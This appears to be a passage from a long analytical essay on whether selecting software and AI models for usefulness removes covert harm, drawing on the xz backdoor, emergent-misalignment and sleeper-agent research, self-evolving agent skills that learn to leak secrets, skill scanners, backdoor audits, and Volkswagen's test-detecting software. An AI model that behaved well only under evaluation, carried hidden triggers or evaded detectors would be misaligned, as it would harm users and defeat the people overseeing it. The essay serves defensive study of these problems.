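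The argument about dismantling also requires the circuitry to be more useful for something else. If a model has spare capacity, or if a plot relies on the same planning ability as honest work, removing the plot may gain nothing. A commenter on the later essay accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, since the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but adds that this may be extremely weak evidence against scheming in a model we already assume to be powerful. The pressure to dismantle seems real but unreliable, since further training on useful tasks weakened some planted backdoors and left others at full strength.

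Byrnes gives the counterexample that people can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He suspects that the brain adjusts desires much more crudely than gradient descent would, so the example applies more to AI systems that learn as brains do than to today's language models. Soares argues that squirrels' failure to invent birth control is hardly evidence that smarter squirrels wouldn't. Similarly, harm might come from general abilities that training rewards, once the model is capable enough or has the opportunity, and then there would be no idle machinery for training to remove. Pope replied that evolution and training work too differently for such comparisons to count as evidence.

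### Half a second at login

In early 2024 Andres Freund, a developer of the database PostgreSQL, was running speed tests. According to the blog post *The XZ Backdoor* (2024), he was trying to reduce interference from other programs when he noticed that sshd, which handles remote logins on Linux computers, was using too much processor time. He traced the problem to liblzma, a library from the compression tool xz. On March 29 he announced in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that someone had planted a backdoor in xz itself.

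The standard version of sshd doesn't use liblzma, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify sshd so that it loads another library, which loads liblzma. The backdoor used this route to replace a function that sshd calls when it checks a login key. Other researchers later found that the backdoor would run commands signed with the attacker's secret key, so nobody without the key could have triggered it by trying different logins.

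The attacker had taken many precautions. The code entered xz only when certain Linux packages were being built, and most of it sat in files that looked like test data. It stayed inactive when someone started sshd from an ordinary terminal, and it tried to detect debugging tools. But as sshd started, the code also ran a slow search through tables of function names in memory. A rejected login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 seconds without it. Freund (2024) explained in a follow-up message that the delay came before sshd's main program began, so a login attempt by a nonexistent user was slow too.

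Suppose the search had taken 5 milliseconds instead of about 508. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a slowdown of $\delta$ at the usual statistical standard, a tester needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

timings of each version, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the timings. If login times typically vary by 50 milliseconds, a single login is enough to reveal the real delay, but a delay of 5 milliseconds takes about 1,600 logins with each version. Each time an attacker makes the code ten times faster, the tester needs a hundred times as many measurements.

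With a delay that small, Freund would probably have noticed nothing. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports a second symptom: valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors, had produced unexpected errors from February 24, immediately after the release of the first infected version. The attacker tried to work around them in the second infected version, released on March 9. When the discovery was announced, the backdoor had mostly reached only pre-release versions of Linux distributions. A faster backdoor would probably have reached the ordinary versions that run on servers. Someone might still have found it later, for example by comparing the release files with xz's public code, which lacked one part of the attack.

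This case gives the hopeful view some support. Even a careful attacker failed to foresee every side effect, and code that has to work on many kinds of computer has many chances to misbehave. An unplanned side effect, a warning about an outdated function, also exposed the event-stream attack. However, attackers who avoid such mistakes don't appear in the record.

Selection for usefulness didn't catch the xz backdoor either. Freund found it while investigating a login delay that most users would have ignored, not while choosing between compression tools. The delay didn't affect compression, so a user who compared xz with its rivals by speed and file size would have had no reason to drop it.

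Selecting against extra resource use is a better defense when the harm grows with the resources it uses. A hidden program that mines cryptocurrency steals computing time, so if it takes too little to notice, it also earns little from each computer. Copying a password, by contrast, takes almost no time because a password is only a few bytes.

### Harms that customers can trace

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) sets out economists' standard account of how reputation keeps sellers honest. A firm that cheats gains once but then loses its future sales, so it stays honest as long as those sales are worth more than the gain. The account assumes that customers discover poor quality after buying and that when a firm cheats one of them, all the others learn of it, but neither assumption holds when the harm is covert.

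Let $G$ be what a firm gains from a harm, and $L$ what it would lose if customers learned of the harm and blamed the firm. Let $d$ be the chance that the harm becomes known, and $a$ the chance that, once it is known, customers trace it to the right product. Reputation deters the harm only if

$$d \times a \times L > G.$$

Suppose a company saves $200,000 by skipping security work and would lose $1 million in sales if customers blamed it for the resulting thefts. If $d$ and $a$ are both 50 percent, the expected loss is $250,000, and doing the work is more profitable. If customers can trace only one theft in ten, the expected loss falls to $50,000, and skipping the work is more profitable, even though the company's reputation is worth the same.

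Rinehart's argument that competition pushes AI companies toward better behavior is most convincing for faults that users can see. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users in 2025, people could see the flattery and knew which product it came from, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But a person whose password has been stolen may have typed it into several programs and websites, and can rarely tell which one leaked it.

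Reputation also has little effect on people who don't plan to stay in business. The attacker behind xz spent about two years earning the project's trust with useful contributions, then used that trust for a single attack. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package when Koi got in touch. A large, well-known company can't disappear so easily, which is a good reason to expect less deliberate theft from it. It is a weaker reason to expect fewer neglected flaws, since the company may not know about them either.

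### Traits that come together

Selection can reduce a hidden harm if the harm tends to accompany something the developer can observe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and 60 of those give noticeably hostile answers, as do 45 of the 900 sound models. A developer who rejects every hostile model keeps 40 faulty ones and 855 sound ones, so the faulty share falls from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. The survival ratio for that round is about 0.42. But repeating the same test would not help, because none of the remaining faulty models is hostile.

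Emergent misalignment suggests that some traits do occur together in this way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant added security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it selected open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. Someone could have rejected the fine-tuned model just from talking with it, without reading its code.

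Two further experiments in the same paper show when this warning sign is missing. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security, the model learned to write the code but did not become hostile. When the model learned to add flaws only if a trigger was present, its answers to other questions were also misaligned only with the trigger, so neither problem was visible without it.

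Later studies disagree about whether training away visible misbehavior also removes the hidden harm. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored good behavior. It also identified internal features that contributed to misbehavior across many subjects, which would explain why a little training had such a broad effect. But MacDiarmid and colleagues gave ordinary safety training, based on chat-like prompts, to models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The models then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when they worked as agents. Training against visible misbehavior may therefore correct a cause it shares with the hidden harm, or it may only teach the model to behave well in situations like those used in training.

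The strength of the link also varies by model. In the replication by Golechha and colleagues, an Olmo model and a GPT-OSS model both learned to cheat, but the Olmo model framed a colleague far more often. A developer who treated framing a colleague as a sign of cheating would have easily caught the Olmo model and probably missed the GPT-OSS model.

### Agents that keep their own skills

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) tested experimentally whether selection for usefulness reduces a harm that it doesn't measure. It studied agents that write skills from their own past work, save them in a library and load them in later tasks, a process researchers call skill evolution. The danger is that an agent may carry out a harmful request, save the procedure as good practice, and repeat it for a user who never asked for anything harmful.

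In one case, a user asked an agent to write a small script that would run automatically whenever someone switched versions of a project and send the project's private settings to an outside address. The user also asked the agent to save this as a skill, as the team's standard convention. Later, in a fresh session, the agent was asked only for the project's standard scripts. It loaded the saved skill and wrote a script that sent the settings out. Without a saved skill, the agent completed the same task safely, and a usefulness score would have been the same in both cases.

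In another task from the same case, selection for usefulness would have favored the harmful version. The agent was asked for a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, that would register itself in the standard way. Without saved skills, the agent wrote nothing. With them, it completed the job, but the result also put all the container's settings, which can include passwords, in the registration message.

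The full test had 25 such episodes, each with 21 tasks:

1. The agent did three malicious tasks, then three related harmless ones, and repeated this cycle twice more.
2. After every three tasks, the evolution method updated the library. Each task started in a new container with a new conversation, so only the saved skills could carry anything over.
3. The agent then did three harmless tasks in a new session with the final library.

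Mao and colleagues tested this with four agent programs, all using the language model MiniMax-M2.7. Five evolution methods worked with all four agents and a sixth worked with only one, giving 21 combinations. Skill evolution raised the completion rate on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and the rate at which agents achieved the harmful goal of malicious tasks in 17. All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills, and 15 of the combinations caused harm in the new session.

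The figure of 17 doesn't mean that the methods were blind to harm. Part of the increase may be general ability, since an agent that gets better at tasks also gets better at harmful ones. Also, as the researchers set them up, three of the six methods counted achieving a malicious task's harmful goal as success. One of these, EvoSkill, treated a refusal as a failure and wrote new skills to fix it. In those cases the methods selected directly for harm, much as a store that follows its ratings would reward a seller for satisfying a customer with bad intentions.

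Harm in the new session is closer to covert harm, because nobody asked for it. That harm depended mostly on what the agents had experienced. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 percent, while usefulness stayed about the same. In two combinations the researchers examined more closely, harm averaged 35.3 percent after only three malicious tasks and 41.3 percent after all nine.

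The most important comparison used one agent program, OpenClaw, with two evolution methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill. One version pruned the skill library by usefulness alone. It could lower a skill's priority or retire it if the skill didn't seem to help with harmless tasks, but it didn't check skills for danger. Averaged across the two methods, this pruning cut harm in the new session from 21.3 to 8.0 percent and raised the share of tasks completed from 53.3 to 72.0 percent.

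SafeEvolve, the defense that Mao and colleagues propose, adds information about safety. A language model marks unsafe steps in each new skill, and a second stage deletes or narrows them. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve counts it against every skill the agent had loaded, and it retires skills with repeated harmful uses. This cut harm to 4.0 percent, but only 40.7 percent of tasks succeeded. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the repaired skill still works on a small set of harmless tasks. It recovered most of the lost usefulness, with harm at 5.3 percent and success at 52.0 percent.

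The averages hide a large difference between the two evolution methods. Each percentage below comes from 75 tasks.

| Treatment of the library | AutoSkill: harmful tasks | AutoSkill: tasks completed | EvoSkill: harmful tasks | EvoSkill: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning or defense added | 11 | 66.7% | 21 | 40.0% |
| Pruning by usefulness alone | 12 | 80.0% | 0 | 64.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 5 | 46.7% | 1 | 34.7% |
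| SafeEvolve-UP | 6 | 62.7% | 2 | 41.3% |

Pruning by usefulness removed all the observed harm with EvoSkill but none with AutoSkill, although the AutoSkill agent became more useful. After pruning, AutoSkill still loaded an unsafe skill in 45.3 percent of the new tasks, exactly as often as before. One possible reason for the difference is that EvoSkill loaded every saved skill into every task, so bad skills could interfere with ordinary work, and pruning them both reduced harm and made the agent more useful. AutoSkill loaded at most five relevant skills, and some of these combined a helpful procedure with an unsafe step, as in the container task. Pruning by usefulness would tend to keep such skills. Mao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the rule from the Price equation that selection lowers an unmeasured harm only when the harm tends to accompany lower usefulness.

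Usefulness scores may not fully explain the result with EvoSkill. The version that pruned by usefulness kept other parts of SafeEvolve, including a check that each skill still loaded, regular maintenance and a limit of 32 skills. Mao and colleagues did not compare it with a version that deleted the same number of skills at random, and random deletion might also have removed some of the harm.

The difference between 8.0 and 4.0 percent is also uncertain. It amounts to 12 versus 6 harmful tasks out of 150, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The three tasks in each session shared a library, which weakens the evidence further. In a sample of 450 tasks that people also labeled, the language model that judged harm wrongly reported it in 12. At that rate, it would report about four false cases in 150 tasks, compared with the six harmful tasks recorded for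 SafeEvolve.

The experiment also does not show that safety must make an agent less useful. Mao and colleagues tried SecureClaw, an existing tool that audits OpenClaw and tightens its security with fixed rules. With SecureClaw, 7 of 150 tasks were still harmful, one fewer than with SafeEvolve-UP, and the agent completed 60.0 percent of its tasks, more than it did with no defense.

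## What further signals would a selection process need?

A selection process can reliably lower covert harm only if it acts on a signal that differs between harmful and harmless candidates. The simplest way to add one is a check that rejects some candidates before anyone compares their usefulness. If the check catches a share $d$ of harmful candidates and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of harmless ones, and the two kinds are otherwise equally likely to survive, the survival ratio is

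$$r = \frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

A check helps only if $d$ is larger than $f$. A check that rejects 90 percent of harmful and harmless entries alike has a $d/f$ ratio of one, so it shrinks the registry without making it safer.

Even a weak check helps. Suppose $d$ is 0.3 and $f$ is 0.02. A registry with 20 harmful packages and 980 harmless ones would keep 14 of the harmful ones and about 960 of the harmless ones, which multiplies the odds of harm by 0.71. Ten such checks in a row would cut the odds to about 3.5 percent of their original value, provided that each catches 30 percent of the harmful packages that got past the others. They would also reject 18 percent of the harmless packages.

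That calculation assumes the checks are independent. If all ten catch the same six packages and miss the same fourteen, the last nine add nothing and can even make selection worse. When the checks miss the same harmful packages but raise different false alarms, ten of them keep 70 percent of the harmful packages and only 82 percent of the harmless ones. The ratio of those two rates is 0.86, worse than the 0.71 from a single check. A selector therefore gains more from checks that observe different things than from many versions of one check.

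### Where a release came from

A digital signature on a package shows that its publisher held a certain key, which is little help once an attacker has stolen the key. Since July 2025 the npm registry has offered an alternative called trusted publishing. A maintainer specifies which GitHub repository may publish the package and which workflow file (a script that builds and releases it) it must use. When the workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity to npm, which issues a credential that expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived password to steal. The release can also carry provenance, a signed record of the repository and build that produced it.

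In October 2026 a flaw in this system became public. npm had identified each repository by its name, although GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number. As Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, a name became free when a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository. Anyone could then register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish new versions of someone else's package. Researchers at Bloom Security counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. When they tried the attack on their own package, the release carried valid provenance that named the attacker's repository.

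GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed the report in June and announced a change on October 2. An unused configuration now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say whether the change covers configurations that had already published, and Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

Even a system without such flaws would show only where a release came from. On September 9, 2026, an attacker who could already change the source code of a small npm package rewrote its release workflow and published a version that opened the user's computer to remote control. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the version had valid provenance and was the latest for about 36 minutes. The security company CloudSEK commented that provenance confirms where software was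 built, but not whether its source code is trustworthy.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measures how well a check of a software release's origin performs. The package installer pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence of its origin. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases, 41 in total, and the rule flagged 17 of them. The other 24 belonged to packages whose earlier releases had no such evidence, so the rule had nothing to compare them with. Attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding their own evidence of origin.

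The rule also stopped pnpm from installing the latest version of 1.6 percent of popular packages and 7.6 percent of recently updated ones. Semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages.

If blocked installs of popular packages are a rough proxy for $f$, the survival ratio on the 41 releases is about 0.6. But Santos-Grueiro also went through npm's malware advisories since 2023. The rule would have flagged at most 12 percent of the 4,229 malicious versions in that larger set, which puts the ratio near 0.9. It flagged none of the 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

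Waiting worked better. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a strict rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of them. Waiting works only if somebody else finds the attack in the meantime, but that could happen even if everyone waited, because security companies scan new releases without needing a victim first, as Endor Labs did with Microsoft's Agent Framework. A day's wait would not have stopped the event-stream attack, whose malicious code went unnoticed for weeks, and it also delays security fixes by a day.

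Another check of origin is to rebuild a package from its public source code and compare the result with the published file. If the two match, nobody added code between the source and the release. This check could have exposed the extra code in the Agent Framework attack. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) automated it on 34,005 packages from four registries in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*. The table gives their results for packages without provenance, and the last column is the product of the other two.

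| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Packages verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

These figures make the registries look better than they are, because Solarin and colleagues left out packages that didn't link to a public repository. A selector who rejected every npm package that failed this check would discard nearly three quarters of them, almost all harmless. Most of the mismatches the researchers examined had ordinary causes, such as a slightly different version of a build tool. A failed match is therefore a reason to inspect a package more closely, but does not by itself justify rejecting it.

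None of these checks catches harm that the legitimate author introduced. An accurate record of postmark-mcp's origin, for example, would have named its real developer without revealing the danger. The checks would also miss a security flaw that an honest programmer overlooked.

### What a package or skill contains and does

Scanners examine the candidate itself. *MalSkillBench* tested twelve detectors on 4,000 harmless skills and 3,944 malicious ones, most of which the researchers had made. The table shows three of the detectors, and its last column applies their rates to 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious. This is the share that researchers confirmed as malicious in February 2026.

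| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Survival ratio | Flags in 100,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 of 4,000 | 0.78 | 35 malicious, 100 harmless |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 82 of 4,000 | 0.73 | 46 malicious, about 2,050 harmless |
| The most balanced detector | 86.6% | 620 of 4,000 | 0.16 | 139 malicious, about 15,500 harmless |

The most balanced detector has by far the best ratio. A marketplace willing to reject 15 percent of its honest skills would benefit from using it as a filter. If the marketplace wants a person to confirm each flag, that person will read more than a hundred harmless skills for every malicious one. At half an hour per skill, the review would take about 7,800 hours. Some tools designed for other purposes did much worse, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found the same trade-off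 between false alarms and missed attacks.

A scanner's $d$ and $f$ depend on how it is tested. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills and 33 of 60 harmless ones, for a ratio of about 0.19. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, it flagged only 10 of 65 malicious skills and none of 13 harmless ones, for a ratio of 0.85. The two studies turned the scanner's output into a verdict in different ways. The second also drew its sample from skills that its own detection methods had already flagged, which makes rival scanners look worse. OSS-Detect-Backdoor, also tested in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, barely separated the two groups, flagging 33 percent of malicious skills and 28 percent of harmless ones, for a ratio of 0.94.

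*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* proposes a method cheap enough to scan a whole marketplace. A small language model reads each skill, and the method ranks the passages by how much of the model's attention they draw. A stronger model then judges the top five. In the laboratory, this caught 11 of 21 malicious skills with no false alarms among 120 harmless ones. Scanning about 135,000 real skills cost roughly $34, but two reviewers with security experience who examined 359 flagged skills could not agree on 121 of them.

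Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, give the best evidence on whether scanners are independent. The ClawHub marketplace shows verdicts from three scanners, which disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. This disagreement would be useful if each scanner caught real problems that the others missed, but it could also mean that the scanners use different definitions or that some verdicts are no better than guesses. Xiong and Zhang had two people label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The scanners caught between 22 and 61 percent of the skills that these people thought deserved review, and a majority vote of the three could not replace the human labels. The labeled skills came from a pool of only 276 that the researchers could match exactly to archived files, so the percentages may not hold for the whole marketplace.

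*MalSkillBench* shows that many tools miss attacks split between written instructions and code. For example, the instructions can tell the agent to download a file that a script later runs, and each half looks ordinary. Scanners built for software packages examine the code, while tools that look for manipulative text examine the instructions. No tested combination of these tools detected the connection between the two. The strongest detector designed for skills caught 98.4 percent of attacks written in code but did far worse on attacks written as instructions.

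Running a skill and recording its conduct can reveal a connection that reading misses. *AgentTrap* (2026) argues for this approach because the best existing scanner it tested flagged only 50 of 91 malicious tasks from the files alone. But a trial run shows only what happens under that trial's conditions. *MalSkillBench* ran every attack it generated in an isolated environment, and the intended harm occurred for 94.5 percent of the attacks in code but only 75.8 percent of those in written instructions. Some of the attacks that did no harm may never work. But an agent may follow an instruction in one run and ignore it in another, so a single harmless run is weak evidence of safety. It is even weaker evidence for code like event-stream's, which acted only inside one program.

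### What happens inside a model

Nobody can read a model's billions of parameters the way a programmer can read a software package line by line. Testers cannot rely on conversation either, as the audits of Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models showed. A white-box audit adds signals from the model's weights or internal activity.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of such audits, published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including invented quirks such as adding chocolate to recipes. Then they trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams audited the model, knowing only that it might behave in worrying ways. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden aim, and the team that could only send it messages did not. The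 test covered only one model and four teams, and the successful teams were helped by searching the training data, which someone who downloads a model usually can't do.

*AuditBench* (2026) had an AI agent audit 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattery or a secret loyalty. Tools that examined a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other models to write many varied prompts for the audited model. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but were little use to the agent, apparently because it failed to act on that evidence. Varied prompts are more likely to reveal a behavior that comes up across a whole subject than a backdoor that needs an exact phrase.

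Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a method for testers who know neither the trigger nor the harm:

1. Take a public model that is presumably clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Give both models a larger and more varied set of prompts.
3. Rank the prompts by how far the activity of the two models differs.

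Because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the reference model learns the suspect's normal behavior without learning the backdoor. For a prompt $x$, one version of the score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert,$$

where $h_l$ is the activity at layer $l$. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to score highly, which gives the tester a clue even without the exact phrase.

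Haselhorst and colleagues graded each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the most relevant prompts came first. On a model built like those in *Sleeper Agents*, the method scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. On the backdoor where it did best, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. But the method would also rank some prompts first on a clean model, so a tester can use it to decide where to look, but not whether to reject the model. It also needs test prompts that are close to the trigger. The researchers specified a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include some.

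*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to look for a trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores are nearly useless alone, because any fine-tuning of the same model affects many of the same tokens. The auditor therefore compares each score with the scores from at least five clean fine-tuned versions and looks for a token that stands out. For the backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

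The method named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and one version flagged none of six clean models. A method that missed one backdoor in five would still have about a 4 percent chance of catching all 14. The models had well under a billion parameters, and the task was artificial. The paper cites another weight-reading technique whose accuracy fell from perfect to little better than chance as models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. An auditor also needs the original model, and two kinds of attacker who planned for the method defeated it. Finding the trigger does not remove the backdoor, which still worked 97 percent of the time after the researchers restored every weight the method had examined.

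A selector can also monitor a model while people use it. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, change the model's parameters slightly, many times over, and record how its error changes on a new input and on a small set of trusted examples. If the errors rise and fall together, the model probably handles the new input by its normal means. If they don't, something unusual may be producing the answer. The amount by which two errors vary together is approximately

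$$\nabla \ell(z)^{\top}\, \Sigma\, \nabla \ell(z'),$$

where the two gradients belong to the new input and a trusted example, and $\Sigma$ describes the changes to the parameters. This is a weighted version of the product that determines whether clean training disturbs a backdoor. The independence from useful work that protects a backdoor from selection can thus give it away to a test that measures independence.

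Keenan and colleagues tested a monitor on backdoored language models. When they compared random pairs of one triggered and one normal input, the monitor scored the triggered input as more suspicious at least 98 percent of the time. This is a strong result for ranking inputs, but the monitor is harder to use when triggers are rare. If one input in a million carries the trigger and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered input.

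Known backdoors may also help auditors find unknown ones. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, broke a model's internal activity into separate features and found five that changed in at least two of three known backdoors. When they suppressed one of these features, the success of a different backdoor, not used in the search, fell by 96 percent. For a similar backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, the largest reduction was 42 percent. If many backdoors share such features, one detector could cover a large family of them, but detectors built on those features would all miss backdoors that lack them.

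Researchers planted the hidden behavior in almost all of these test models, so the results don't give a value of $d$ for backdoors made by real attackers. Most users also can't apply the methods themselves, because they reach the leading commercial models through a website or an app and have no access to the weights. They depend on the developer, or on an outside auditor the developer gives access to.

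### What reaches the people harmed

A selector can also measure harm directly where it occurs. In the best-known example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from 2008 with software that recognized the pattern of an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, which helped the cars' fuel economy and performance. It worked like a backdoor in reverse, because the trigger, an emissions test, stopped the harm instead of starting it.

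Buyers compared price, mileage and power, and the cheating cars did well. Their exhaust harmed whoever breathed it, but nobody with asthma could have traced an attack to a particular car. Regulators measured nitrogen oxides, but in a laboratory, where the cheating cars behaved like clean ones, so repeating the test would not have exposed them. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies the same for models that behave alike in every test.

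In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Years of official testing had missed the excess emissions. The road test measured the same gas, but under conditions that the Volkswagens' software did not recognize as a test.

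The discovery did not remove the cars at once. After the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its new models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

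Someone judging an AI model could likewise measure its work in ordinary use, without signs of an evaluation. The results could differ greatly from those under evaluation, as they did in peralice's small test of Fable 5.2.

Reports from users and victims are easier to collect than independent measurements, but they cover only harm that somebody notices and traces to its source. They also need a recipient who will respond. CloudSEK found that neither the maintainer nor the main public databases had issued a warning 11 days after the September attack on npm. Bloom Security says GitHub did not answer six follow-up messages about the trusted publishing flaw.

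Several laws now require some reports or make compensation easier to claim. From September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. California's frontier AI law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens lives. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and do not require victims to prove that the maker was careless.

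These laws leave out much of the harm that selection misses. California's definition of a critical incident concerns catastrophic risks, deaths and injuries, so it wouldn't normally cover an agent that leaks passwords. The European laws largely exempt free software published outside any business, which includes many packages and skills. A duty to report begins only when the maker knows about the harm, so it can shorten the time between discovery and removal, but only after someone has discovered the harm.

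### When inspection deters

Inspecting every candidate closely is expensive, but a selector can inspect a few at random and punish those it catches. Let $G$ be what a maker gains by cheating, $i$ the share of cases that get an inspection, $d$ the chance that an inspection catches a cheat, and $P$ the penalty. Cheating stops paying when

$$i \times d \times P > G.$$

Suppose cheating gains 1, inspectors examine 5 percent of cases, and they catch half the cheats they examine. A cheat then has a 2.5 percent chance of being penalized, so the penalty must exceed 40 to outweigh the gain on average. If inspectors examine twice as many cases, a penalty just over 20 is enough.

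False alarms weaken deterrence because honest makers are sometimes penalized too. Deterrence depends on how much cheating raises the expected penalty, so the condition becomes $i(d-f)P > G$. With $f$ at 0.02, the penalty in the example must exceed about 42. As $f$ approaches $d$, honesty protects makers less and less from punishment, until no penalty can deter cheating.

In the Volkswagen case, $d$ was close to zero under the official test because the software was designed to recognize that test. The expected penalty from the test was therefore almost nothing, even though American law already allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car. Road tests raised $d$, and the scandal eventually cost the company more than $30 billion.

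Penalties deter only those who can be punished and expect to be. A car company has assets and a reputation, and its staff can go to prison, as two Volkswagen employees did in the United States. The anonymous publisher of a malicious skill may have nothing to lose except an account. If the account is worth only twice what the theft gains, a registry that catches half the malicious skills it inspects would have to inspect every skill just to make the publisher's expected loss equal the gain. Registries could give new publishers more to lose by asking for a deposit or proof of identity, though this would also turn away some honest volunteers.

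Penalties do not remove a planted trigger. A fine after release does not change a model's parameters, and the training penalties in *Sleeper Agents* were never applied to the model's response to the real trigger. The person who put poisoned documents on the web may be impossible to find.

The company that releases the model can still respond, even if it did not plant the backdoor. Suppose an audit costs 1 and finds half of all backdoors, 1 percent of models have one, and there is an even chance that victims will trace the damage to the company. On average, the audit then saves the company 0.25 percent of what a traced backdoor would cost it, so the audit pays for itself only if that cost is more than 400. The threshold is this high because backdoors are rare, the audit misses half of them, and victims trace the damage only half the time. A better audit would lower the threshold.

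## What happens once the new signal is itself selected on?

Adding a detector to the selection criterion changes what a system must do to be selected. Suppose a company recommends the most accurate document converters, but now rejects any that a theft detector flags. A converter can pass the detector by stealing nothing or by stealing in a way it misses. The detector doesn't distinguish between the two, so any theft it misses is still covert harm.

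How much this matters depends on how people use the detector. A selector can run it on finished candidates and reject those it flags. A trainer can build it into the reward, so that every flag pushes the model toward behavior that raises no flag. The detector's owner can also publish it, which lets makers test their own work before submitting it.

### One detector, three uses

Suppose half of all candidates are bad, and a detector catches 80 percent of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good ones. Of 1,000 finished candidates, 100 bad ones and 450 good ones pass, so the share of bad candidates falls from 50 to 18 percent.

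Suppose a trainer penalizes every flag, and the bad candidates learn to avoid the detector without becoming any better. If the catch rate drops to zero, all 500 bad candidates pass with the 450 good ones, so 53 percent of those that pass are bad. That is worse than having no detector, because the only candidates it still rejects are good.

Training may also make some bad candidates good, since a candidate can avoid a flag by stopping its harmful behavior. The table shows the share of passing candidates that are bad, assuming the detector still rejects 10 percent of the good ones.

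| Bad candidates that training makes good | Detector still catches 80% | Detector catches 40% | Detector catches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 40% | 53% |
| Half | 7% | 18% | 27% |
| Nine in ten | 1% | 3% | 6% |

If the detector ends up catching nothing, training has to make two thirds of the bad candidates good to match filtering. A developer can't tell from the number of flags whether it has done so. Before training, the detector raises 450 flags per 1,000 candidates. If training makes nine in ten of the bad candidates good and the detector still works, it raises 135. If training makes none of them good and the detector catches nothing, it raises only 50, so a developer who judged by the number of flags would prefer the worse outcome.

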